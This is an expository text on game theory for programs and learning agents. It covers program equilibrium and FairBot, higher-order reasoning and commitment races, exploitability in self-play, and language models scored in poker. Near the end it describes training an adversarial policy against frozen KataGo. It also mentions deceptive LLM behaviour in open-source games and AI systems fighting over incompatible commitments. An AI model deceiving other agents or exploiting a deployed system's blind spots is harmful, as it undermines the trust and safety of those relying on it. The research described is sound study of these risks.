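In a repeated game, players can punish a deviation only in a later round, after the deviator has gained from it. Programs that read each other's code before acting can respond to one within the same round.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a game in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one while the other's program stayed the same. Let run(p | q) be the action that program p takes after reading program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1's payoff is

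*U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p | q), run(q | p)).*

If player 1 replaces p with p′, both players' actions can change, because q now reads p′ instead of p. The fixed-others rule holds q constant but allows its action to vary.

Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit it get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium of a one-shot game.

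Unlike the other twin in the argument about identical twins, the other player's program stays the same when one player deviates, and it defects because it detects the difference. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Fourny notes that program equilibrium does not require that the two programs would still match if one player had chosen differently.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem. In any finite game, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies, as long as each player gets at least its minimax value. If one player's program differs from the agreed text, all the others hold that player to its minimax value. The players need no patience, because a deviator never gains for a round before being punished. As in repeated games, the outcome can be bad for everyone. In the dial game, a hundred identical programs could set every dial to 99 in a single round. If one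 prisoner submitted a different program, the other 99 programs would set their dials to 100, and the temperature would be at least 99.3.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Checking for an exact copy is fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example that two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

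In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that look for proofs. One of these, FairBot, reads the other program and searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

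When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with it. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, determines which occurs. Löb showed that a formal system can prove a statement of the form "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself, even though the statement only expresses trust in the system's own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case, because it follows that if Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

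The argument for cooperation, which Vladimir Slepnev discovered, runs as follows:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. Suppose P has a proof. FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on how FairBot works, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic also proves P.
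5. Both FairBots find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

No similar argument leads to defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates, not when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two differently written FairBots also cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues show by applying Löb's theorem to the statement that both cooperate.

A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots with a high enough limit still cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result by computer. They also analysed a program that seems friendlier, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the names of the two actions turns FairBot into this program,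 so the argument above shows that two copies defect against each other. When it meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

For two FairBots to be an equilibrium, it must also be true that neither player would gain by submitting another program. There are three possibilities:

| What the new program does | FairBot's response | Deviator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and FairBot can prove it | Cooperates | 2 |
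| Cooperates, but FairBot cannot prove it | Defects | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 |

The third row relies on the assumption that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so no proof of cooperation exists for a program that defects. The deviator never gets more than the payoff of 2 it had before deviating. An analyst who held FairBot's action fixed would wrongly assign a defector a payoff of 3.

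Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. FairBot also isn't the best choice against every opponent. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, though it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

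Programs can also avoid the endless loop of simulations without using proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends once one of them cooperates outright. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate. With three players, the simulations may never end, because each one may start two more.

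Each of these programs must be able to observe what the other will actually do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can make their programs take any action without changing what the other program observes, pure program equilibria have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs does not solve this problem if the program can behave differently on other inputs.

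### Language models that read policies as code

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to apply program equilibrium to agents that learn. Most such agents are neural networks with millions of parameters. One network cannot easily take another as input, partly because networks with very different parameters can behave alike. Lin and colleagues instead had a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write each agent's policy as Python code.

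One agent's code stays fixed while the language model reads it and writes a policy for the other agent in response. The system tests the new code for errors, plays it against the fixed code, and revises the model's instructions using written feedback on the errors and payoffs. After several revisions, the agents switch roles. The algorithm returns the pair of policies that had the highest total payoff.

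Lin and colleagues tested this on three games in which both players choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. The agents quickly reached the best outcome in all three. In the Climbing Game, for example, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. The agents learned to choose the first action every time, for a combined payoff of 22.

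In a fourth, harder test, two agents moved around a 5 × 5 grid and could collect food only by loading it at the same time. Some episodes came close to the best observed score of about 0.554, but average performance was unstable and fell late in the run. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs to be more robust.

These experiments do not test the kind of cooperation that FairBot achieves. The players had identical interests, so neither could gain by exploiting the other, and the best outcome in the Climbing Game is already a Nash equilibrium without any code-reading. An outcome that gives each player 7 is also a Nash equilibrium, and alternating best responses could have got stuck there. The language model also read the other player's code only while writing the policies; the final policies do not read it. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs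 in Open-Source Games* (2025) with presenting the same basic idea first, and report that such studies have found both cooperative and deceptive behaviour.

### Levels of strategic reasoning

Lin and colleagues' algorithm improves one agent's code while holding the other's fixed, even though the other agent will rewrite its own code on its next turn. An agent that anticipated the rewrite might choose different code.

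The fixed-others rule has now applied to an action in Cournot's market, to a policy in the repeated game and to a program here. In each case, one can ask why the analysis stops there. Diffractor, the pseudonymous author of the 2021 post *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, arranges the possibilities in a hierarchy:

| Level | What the player chooses | Example in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Acting | An action | Go straight |
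| 1. Reacting | An action, given the other's action | Swerve if the other goes straight, and go straight if the other swerves |
| 2. Planning | An action, given how the other reacts | Go straight, because the other will then swerve |
| 3. Shaping | A way of reacting, given how the other plans | Commit to going straight if this would make the other swerve |
| 4. Resisting | A way of planning, given how the other shapes incentives | Ignore threats, so that making them does not pay |

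From level 2 on, a strategy at level n + 2 takes the other player's strategy at level n + 1 and returns a strategy at level n. If one player is exactly one level above the other, repeating this step eventually gives an action for each.

In Chicken, the player one level above the other has an advantage. Against a driver 2 who always best-responds, driver 1 gets 4 by going straight and only 1 by swerving. Driver 1 therefore commits to going straight, perhaps by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But if both drivers reason this way, both go straight and get 0, because each wrongly assumes that the other will best-respond.

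Nisan's 2021 post *My take on higher-order game theory* describes a similar case in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player commits to being 51% as likely to cooperate as the other. With the payoffs used here, the other player gets 1 by defecting and 1.02 by cooperating, so it cooperates. The first player then gets 2.49, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. If both players make this commitment, however, each must be 51% as likely to cooperate as the other. This is possible only if neither cooperates at all, so both get 1.

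Abram Demski uses this kind of reasoning to object to Nash equilibrium. He argues that a player who knows the other will best-respond should choose the response function that leads the other to behave most favourably, even if that function sometimes calls for a response that isn't the best one. But both players can't do this at once, because if both are choosing response functions, each would gain by moving up another level and taking the other's method of choosing as given. Demski also expects that moving up will make it harder to determine which equilibrium the players would reach.

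### Commitment races

The player who commits first has an advantage, so each player has a reason to hurry. In the 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences may make commitments before they have thought them through. An agent that waited would learn more about the other, but the other might commit first.

A commitment influences another player only if that player learns of it or predicts it before making its own commitment, so "first" does not refer to clock time here. Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels an hour apart will still crash if neither knows what the other has done.

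Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. They define fairness differently, so when they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying and they fight. Both would have preferred to settle on one definition beforehand. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, similarly argues that agents can make cooperation possible by conditioning their commitments on each other's, as in program equilibrium, but that the ability to commit can also lock them into incompatible demands.

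### Treating the players as equals

Diffractor's hierarchy requires one player to be a level above the other. If both are at the same level, their actions can be worked out in two ways, depending on whose strategy comes first, and the results may differ. Telling each player to find the other's level and go one higher does not help, because two identical players would keep raising their levels forever. With three players, the problem can arise even if one is a level above the other two, since those two share a level.

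*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) proposed the metathreat hierarchy, which puts all players at the same level and addresses a weakness of exact-copy programs. Two players could submit "cooperate with probability p if the other program is the same, and otherwise defect". This is an equilibrium for every p from 0 to 1, and each player gets 1 + p, so the players may get stuck at a low p. Kosoy describes such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The program punishes anyone who does not cooperate with probability p, anyone who fails to make that threat, and so on. If the tower were finite, nothing would enforce the highest threat, and the threats below it would fail in turn.

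At the first level of the metathreat hierarchy, each player chooses a rule, possibly random, for reacting to the other's action. The analyst starts with any pair of actions and repeatedly lets each player react to the other's latest action. Kosoy requires each rule to have at least one action that it plays with positive probability whatever the other player does, so the long-run frequencies of the action pairs do not depend on the starting pair. Payoffs are averaged over those frequencies, and neither player moves first.

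Suppose both players cooperate if the other cooperated, and otherwise cooperate with probability 0.01. From any starting point, they eventually both cooperate and then never stop. A player who switched to always defecting would get an average of 1.02 instead of 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at this level. Kosoy applies an extra stability test, in which players occasionally choose inferior rules but choose the worst ones least often, and conjectures that only mutual cooperation passes it. This depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

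At the second level, players choose rules for reacting to each other's first-level rules. The same procedure gives a frequency for every pair of first-level rules, and a random draw selects the pair that determines the actions. In Chicken, one draw might have driver 1 go straight and driver 2 do the opposite of driver 1, while another reverses the roles. This can coordinate the drivers only if both know the result of the draw. Diffractor concludes that the hierarchy in effect assumes that players can observe shared random bits. Kosoy left open whether adding such bits explicitly would make a difference at high levels.

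The analyst still has to choose how many levels to include. Kosoy did not know whether the results would converge as the number of levels grows. Nisan suggests that the levels may have a limit, an infinite-order agent with nothing above it, but has not worked out the mathematics.

### Whether any level is the right one

The regress suggests that no single reaction rule is correct for every game. Each level holds something about the other player fixed, and a player who could influence that thing would have a reason to consider the next level. Logic alone gives no reason to stop at actions, policies or programs.

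Going up a level also tends to add equilibria. Any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in programs, because players can submit programs that ignore each other and always take the equilibrium actions. Threats then make further outcomes stable. The table shows this for games from earlier sections, assuming that each is played once and nobody randomises:

| Game | Stable if the other players' actions are fixed | Stable if their programs are fixed |
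|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both defect; both cooperate |
| Chicken | One swerves and the other goes straight | The same, and both swerve |
| Dial game | 30 degrees | Any temperature from 30 to 99.3 degrees |
| Two firms choosing output | 40 units each | Any outputs that keep the price above zero |

In the last row, each firm's program is set to make 120 units, enough to drive the price to zero, if the other firm submits a different program.

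Older theories that allow for reactions have a similar effect. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, showed that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an equilibrium at higher levels of his hierarchy of response rules. Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, reviews a method that grew out of Howard's work. Under this method, a player rejects a deviation if another player could then improve its own position in a way that leaves the deviator no better off than before. This makes mutual cooperation stable, and every pure Nash equilibrium remains stable too. Extra tests such as Kosoy's can reduce the number of equilibria, but they need their own justification.

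One reply to the regress is to count computation against a player's payoff. A commenter on Diffractor's post argues that much of the recursion then disappears, because a lower but safer payoff may be worth accepting. In Chicken, a driver gains 3 by moving from following to leading, so it should not do the extra reasoning if that would reduce its payoff by more than 3. This can limit how many levels of reasoning a player uses, but more than one equilibrium may remain. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Lance Fortnow reduces a player's payoff for every step its program takes, and still proves a general folk theorem.

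In a real system, the correct reaction rule can differ between agents depending on who commits first. Suppose one company publishes an agent's code and cannot change it afterwards, and a second company reads the code before designing its own agent. The second company should treat the first agent's program as fixed, while the first company should expect the second to make a best response. If the first company publishes FairBot, the second does best to cooperate, and both get 2. If the first publishes Nisan's 51% rule instead, it gets 2.49 and the second gets 1.02.

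An analyst can choose between predictions by finding out who has published code, who can read it and who can still change it. Kreps and Scheinkman similarly used the timing of capacity and price decisions to choose between Cournot's and Bertrand's predictions. These facts help less before anyone has committed, because both companies would then want to publish first.

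## Self-play in poker, board games and other contests

Unlike the programs in the previous section, most trained agents cannot read each other's policies. They usually learn by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that brought higher rewards. In a contest, the agent needs an opponent to practise against. If that opponent doesn't learn during practice, the agent is trained under the fixed-others rule. Researchers then often use the same rule to measure how good the trained agent is.

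### Training against a fixed copy

Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. A basic version repeats three steps:

1. Put a copy of the agent in the game and switch off the copy's learning.
2. Train the agent against the copy until it stops improving.
3. Replace the copy with the newly trained agent and start again.

In step 2 the copy has a frozen policy, which means it still responds to what happens in the game but no longer learns. The learning agent can therefore treat it as part of the environment.

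*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train agents that make a team's decisions in a race between two cars. On each lap, an agent decides how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for new tyres. It receives full information about its own car, but only what a rival team could observe about the other car, such as its tyre age and the gap between the two. Each agent starts with a frozen policy for racing alone and learns to correct that policy's decisions when it has an opponent.

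Fieni and colleagues changed the basic loop so that agents would not learn to beat only one opponent. When the learning agent's rating exceeded the best so far by 10 points, they added its policy to a pool. For each race, they picked the opponent at random from the pool's top-ranked policies. Training took about three hours on one workstation.

The strongest agent, A, stopped for tyres twice in every race but changed the timing to suit its opponent. Against agent B it stopped on lap 19, three laps earlier than B. Its fresh tyres made it faster, and it was ahead by the time B had made its own stop. Racing teams call this an undercut. A won by 12.82 seconds and also beat the other two agents in the final comparison. These wins do not show how A would do against a strategy designed to beat it. Fieni and colleagues suggest analysing the policies for Nash equilibria in future work.

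An agent can learn to beat its previous copy without becoming harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that the first copy always plays Rock. The agent learns to play Paper, then Scissors to beat Paper, then Rock again to beat Scissors. Each new agent beats the one before it but is as easy to beat as the first. Training against a pool of policies can help, because no policy earns more than 0 on average against a pool that contains Rock, Paper and Scissors in equal numbers.

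### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a profile is from a Nash equilibrium. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the average of the players' deviation gains under the fixed-others rule. With n players and the notation used earlier,

*Exploitability(s) = (1/n) Σ [max over t of uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],*

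where the sum runs over the players i. It is zero exactly when s is a Nash equilibrium. If both players always play Rock, either could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by playing Paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both play Rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, the best deviation is still Paper, but it earns only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Other researchers report the sum of the gains or the largest one, so the numbers in different papers are not always comparable.

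To compute a deviation gain exactly, one fixes the other players' policies and finds the best policy against them. In Kuhn poker, for example, two players each put 1 chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent bets another chip, and that the opponent always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. The king is then twice as likely as the jack. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average loss of 2/3 of a chip. Folding loses 1, so calling is better. If the opponent bet with the jack only a third of the time, the king would be three times as likely, and calling and folding would both lose 1 chip on average.

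A computer can repeat this calculation for every decision, working backwards from the end of the game. Because the player doesn't see the opponent's card, the computer must choose one action for all the situations the player cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has only 12 such decisions, but full-sized poker has far too many for this method.

For large games, researchers often estimate the gain from deviating by training an attacker against the frozen policy. The result is a lower bound, since a better attacker may exist. Fan and Farina note that another common test is to have the agent play a fixed opponent that it did not face in training.

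One study tested a new training method using both exact exploitability and matches. Good poker play involves random choices, and random choices later in a hand make it hard to tell whether an earlier action was good. The method averages over the later actions the policy might have chosen, instead of relying on the one it chose. In games small enough for an exact calculation, this lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with other well-tuned methods. In two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, where exploitability could not be calculated, the trained agent won on average against Slumbot, a strong poker program. That result does not measure how much a specialised attacker could win from the agent.

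### Why the rule does little harm in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. Let u(x, y) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 follows policy x and player 2 follows policy y, so that player 2's payoff is −u(x, y). Suppose that (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium and let v = u(x, y), which is called the value of the game. If player 1 switches to another policy x′, there are two cases to compare:

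- If player 2 keeps y, player 1 gets u(x′, y). This is at most v, because (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium.
- If player 2 reacts as well as possible, it picks the reply that makes player 1's payoff as low as it can. Keeping y is one of the replies available, so player 1 gets no more than in the first case.

In symbols,

*min over y′ of u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ v.*

A deviation that is unprofitable against a fixed opponent is therefore also unprofitable against one that reacts well. It could still be profitable if the opponent reacted badly, for example by answering Paper with Rock.

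Likewise, player 2 cannot gain by leaving y while player 1 follows x, so x guarantees player 1 at least v whatever player 2 does. This guarantee needs no assumption about how player 2 reacts, and it holds even if player 2 has studied x or keeps learning during play, as long as player 2 cannot predict player 1's random choices.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player picks. Suppose that (x, y) and (x*, y*) are both equilibria, with values v and v* to player 1, whose payoff is u. Since x guarantees player 1 at least v, and y* holds player 1 to at most v*, we have v ≤ u(x, y*) ≤ v*. Exchanging the two equilibria gives v* ≤ v, so the values are equal. If player 1 plays x and player 2 plays y*, both therefore get the same payoff as in either equilibrium.

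The argument also covers games in which the two payoffs add up to a constant. The Formula 1 race appears to be one, although Fieni and colleagues call it a non-zero-sum game. Their reward is minus the time gap to the other car, added up over the laps, plus a bonus for winning. If both cars receive this reward, the time gaps cancel and only the winner gets the bonus, so the payoffs add up to the bonus unless the race ends in a dead heat.

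The reaction rule still affects which profiles are stable. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that a deviator's opponent best-responds to the deviator's new move probabilities, without seeing the actual move. A player who leaves (Rock, Rock) for Paper would then face Scissors and lose. No policy earns more than 0 against such an opponent, so (Rock, Rock) is stable. The table gives the larger of the two players' deviation gains.

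| Profile | Opponent's policy fixed | Opponent reacts as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each move 1/3 of the time, both players | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, Rock | +1 | 0 |
| Rock, Scissors | +2 | +1 |

More generally, if players may randomise, a profile is stable under the best-reaction rule exactly when it gives player 1 a payoff of v. If player 1 were getting more than v, player 2 could switch to an equilibrium policy and hold player 1 to v. If player 1 were getting less, player 1 could switch to an equilibrium policy and secure v. Both reaction rules therefore give the same value for the game, but many more profiles are stable under the best-reaction rule.

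That difference matters to anyone who wants to use a policy from a stable profile. Always playing Rock belongs to a stable profile under the best-reaction rule, but any opponent who notices can win every round. A Nash equilibrium policy can't be exploited this way in this kind of game.

### More players and mixed interests

The guarantee fails when the game has a third player, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose that three players each show heads or tails, and a player who shows a different side from the other two pays each of them 1. All three showing heads is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would pay 2. But if players 2 and 3 both switch to tails, player 1 loses 2 while following its equilibrium policy. No other policy would guarantee player 1 the equilibrium payoff of 0. Its best option is to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which loses 1 on average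 if the other two always match each other.

In general-sum games, a player's equilibrium payoff can depend on the other player keeping to the equilibrium, even when there are only two players. In Chicken, the driver who goes straight in equilibrium gets 4 if the other driver swerves, but 0 if the other driver also goes straight. Combining policies from different equilibria can also fail, since the drivers crash if each follows the equilibrium in which that driver goes straight and the other swerves.

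In all these games, zero exploitability means that no player would gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, it also means that each policy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. Other games lack this general guarantee, and their equilibria are harder to find. Several standard methods provably approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but computer scientists know of no efficient method for general-sum games and have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that one exists.

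When several agents learn at the same time, the gain from deviating is hard to define. If one agent had followed a different policy, the game would have gone through different situations, and the other agents would have learned from different data. As D'Andrea and Light (2026) point out in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the recorded history alone does not determine what that agent would have earned. One would also have to specify how the others would have learned.

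They avoid this by applying the fixed-others rule at each moment of learning. Whenever play reaches a situation, their measure compares the agent's current policy there with each single action it could take. It assumes that the other agents keep the policies they have at that moment, and that the agent returns to its own current policy after the action. The measure then identifies the single action that would have gained the most over all visits to that situation.

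D'Andrea and Light prove that, under mild conditions, two common kinds of reinforcement learning make this gain shrink towards zero, even if the policies never settle down. For one of them, the average gain has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to the cube root of the number of completed games, so a thousand times as many games reduce the bound by a factor of ten. The measure leaves out an agent's influence on what the others learn, so an agent might still earn more through that influence.

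### What a deviation does to the other player

In a two-player zero-sum game, the other player loses exactly what a deviator gains, but in a general-sum game the other player may lose more, lose nothing or even gain. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) measured both the deviator's gain and the effect on the other player. They trained pairs of agents that each had two objectives, such as catching prey and saving energy, weighted by importance.

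To test a pair, they froze one agent's policy and looked for a better policy for the other. They trained a new policy for 600 games, tried a few simple hand-written strategies, and kept whichever did best. They recorded how the frozen agent fared against it. The table compares two ways of training the original agents. Under the two-phase method, the agents explored for 2,000 games without regard to reward before learning to score well. Under the independent method, the agents explored by occasionally choosing random actions. The figures are averages over 10 training runs and 60 sets of weights.

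| Game | Training method | Deviator's gain | Other agent's payoff before | Other agent's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Two-phase | 10.5 | 19.2 | 26.0 |
| | Independent | 25.5 | 3.2 | 25.4 |
| Traffic lights | Two-phase | 7.1 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| | Independent | 14.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Resource race | Two-phase | 3.1 | 19.0 | 20.8 |
| | Independent | 18.1 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Negotiation | Two-phase | 5.8 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
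| | Independent | 18.5 | 61.9 | 73.6 |

The largest side effect is in the predator game. Two predators can catch small prey nearby or a stag far away that is worth ten times as much. Both get the full reward for every catch, but each is penalized only for its own movement. Agents trained by the independent method almost never found the stag. If one switched to hunting it, that agent gained a lot, and the other agent's payoff rose from 3.2 to 25.4 although it behaved as before.

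The large deviation gains come mostly from poor exploration. When Lin and colleagues moved the stag close to the start, the gain in this game was 4.1 for the independent method and 6.8 for the two-phase method. All these gains are lower bounds, because the search may have missed better deviations.

A deviation's effect on the other agent can help an analyst judge whether the fixed-others rule is realistic, although, as Lin and colleagues note, it does not measure how close a pair is to equilibrium. In the negotiation game, the other agent loses about 3 points when one agent deviates from the two-phase policies, so it may have a reason to change its policy too. An agent that benefits from a deviation may also want to change. For example, a predator whose partner has started to hunt might save energy by staying still. The measurements do not show how either agent would respond, because its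 policy was frozen.

### Learning an equilibrium from recorded play

When an agent can learn only from records of past games, the reaction rule determines which records it needs. Suppose a log of Prisoner's Dilemma games contains only rounds in which both players defected or exactly one did. Under the fixed-others rule, this is enough to confirm that mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, because each player got 1 and would have got 0 by cooperating alone. Testing mutual defection under the copying rule would also require rounds of mutual cooperation, which the log lacks.

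Researchers call this requirement unilateral coverage. The records must cover the equilibrium and every situation in which only one player deviates from it. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, compare this with covering every combination of actions. With five players and ten actions each, there are 100,000 combinations, but the number of records needed for unilateral coverage grows with the total number of actions across players, which is 50. Chen and Zhang credit Qiwen Cui and Simon Du with showing in 2022 that unilateral coverage is necessary for learning a Nash equilibrium from records.

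To measure coverage, one divides how often a combination of actions would occur after a deviation by how often it appears in the records. A combination that would occur 20% of the time but makes up 1% of the records has a ratio of 20. The largest ratio over all deviations by one player must be finite, and learning needs more data as it increases.

To check whether the records cover all deviations from an equilibrium, one has to know the equilibrium, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Chen and Zhang avoid this circularity by requiring the records to cover deviations from a known reference policy instead. They also subtract a penalty from each player's reward when that player moves away from the reference policy.

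With this penalty, the error is inversely proportional to the number of records rather than to its square root, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The result applies to games in which a single function approximately tracks every player's gain from deviating alone, and the equilibrium is that of the game with the penalty included.

### Imitating experts

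Agents can also learn by copying the recorded behaviour of experts. With a single agent, a close copy performs almost as well as the expert. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that with several agents, even policies that match the recorded behaviour perfectly can be easy for an opponent to exploit, because the records may contain nothing about situations that arise only after someone deviates.

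Suppose that two patient experts play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and follow the equilibrium from the section on repeated games, in which a defection ends cooperation forever. The records show only cooperation, so an imitator that always cooperates matches every recorded action. But the imitator never punishes defection, so the threat that kept the experts cooperating is gone. An opponent that defects gains 1 in every round, which adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

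If the experts visited every possible situation, a perfect copy of their actions would be a Nash equilibrium too. Matching only how often they visited each situation is not enough, because players can reach the same situations through different actions with very different rewards.

Bergerault and colleagues obtain a guarantee for imperfect copies when each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever policies the others follow. Let ε measure the average difference between the imitators' and the experts' action probabilities, for the player that is copied least accurately. If the rewards in each round lie between −1 and 1, then with n players and discount factor δ, no player can gain more than

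*2nε/(1 − δ)²*

by deviating from the copied policies. For two players with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4, compared with a largest conceivable gain of 20. With δ = 0.99 the bound rises to 400 when no gain could exceed 200, so the copies would have to be much more accurate for it to be useful.

Dominance helps because a player's best response stays the same when copying errors slightly change the other players' policies. In other games, a small error by one imitator can completely change another player's best response. Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to such games by adding a term for how sensitive the best responses are to these errors.

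### Scoring language models against one equilibrium

Exploitability gives one number for a whole profile, but researchers may want to know which decisions were bad. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored every decision that three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters made in five small zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. The main runs included almost 1.2 million decisions. The models' opponents had frozen policies and ranged from a program that always bets to one that plays an equilibrium.

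For comparison, Kingston and colleagues computed one approximate equilibrium for each game with the CFR+ algorithm. At each decision, this kind of algorithm tracks how much more each action would have earned against the opponent's policies so far, and chooses actions with higher totals more often. The players' average policies approach an equilibrium. The reference policies had an exploitability of at most 0.013% of the largest payoff in the game, so they were accurate enough for the comparison.

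The models often failed to use the information they had. The reference policy varied its actions with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these, the model chose the same action whenever it had the same options. This was when the models always gave their most probable answer, and it became much less common when their answers were chosen with a little randomness. The models also stated a probability for each of the opponent's possible hidden cards, dice or moves. On average, 25 to 29 percentage points would have to move from some possibilities to others to match the correct probabilities against an equilibrium opponent.

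A difference from the reference policy is not necessarily a mistake. Kingston and colleagues give three reasons, all of which are easy to see in simple games:

- A game can have many equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the player who moves first can bluff with the jack at any rate from 0 to 1/3 and still be in equilibrium, if the rest of its policy fits. The reference uses only one of these rates.
- Different actions can be equally good. When the opponent bluffs at the rate that makes calling and folding with the queen equal, a player who always folds loses nothing compared with one who mixes.
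- Against a weak opponent, the equilibrium policy may not be the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing Paper earns 1 per round against an opponent that always plays Rock, while the equilibrium policy earns 0. A score based on distance from equilibrium would penalise Paper.

The equally good actions make a large difference in practice. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger game than Kuhn, between 83% and 88% of each model's actions were within 0.01 payoff units of the best action, assuming that play then followed the reference. Kingston and colleagues therefore treat distance from the reference as a description of how a model plays, not as a measure of how much it loses. Because the opponents were frozen, one could also calculate the best response to each and use it to credit a model for exploiting a weak opponent. A model can do well on that measure and badly against an opponent that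 is trying to exploit it, or the reverse.

### Attacks on fixed Go programs

A game-playing program usually keeps the same policy from one release to the next, and anyone who wants to beat it can practise against it as often as they like. The fixed-others rule is true for this attacker, and the deviation gain is what they can actually win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes such attacks on KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play that is stronger than any human. The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to steer games towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a closed loop, a kind of group that KataGo judges badly. It won even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs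 without a computer's help.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium policy would not be exploitable. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, but its policy was still highly exploitable. Self-play had rarely led to the positions in which KataGo played badly, and ordinary opponents did not know how to reach them.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the attack, from December 2022. Online players kept finding new variants, and the developers added those too, until such games made up a few tenths of a percent of the total.

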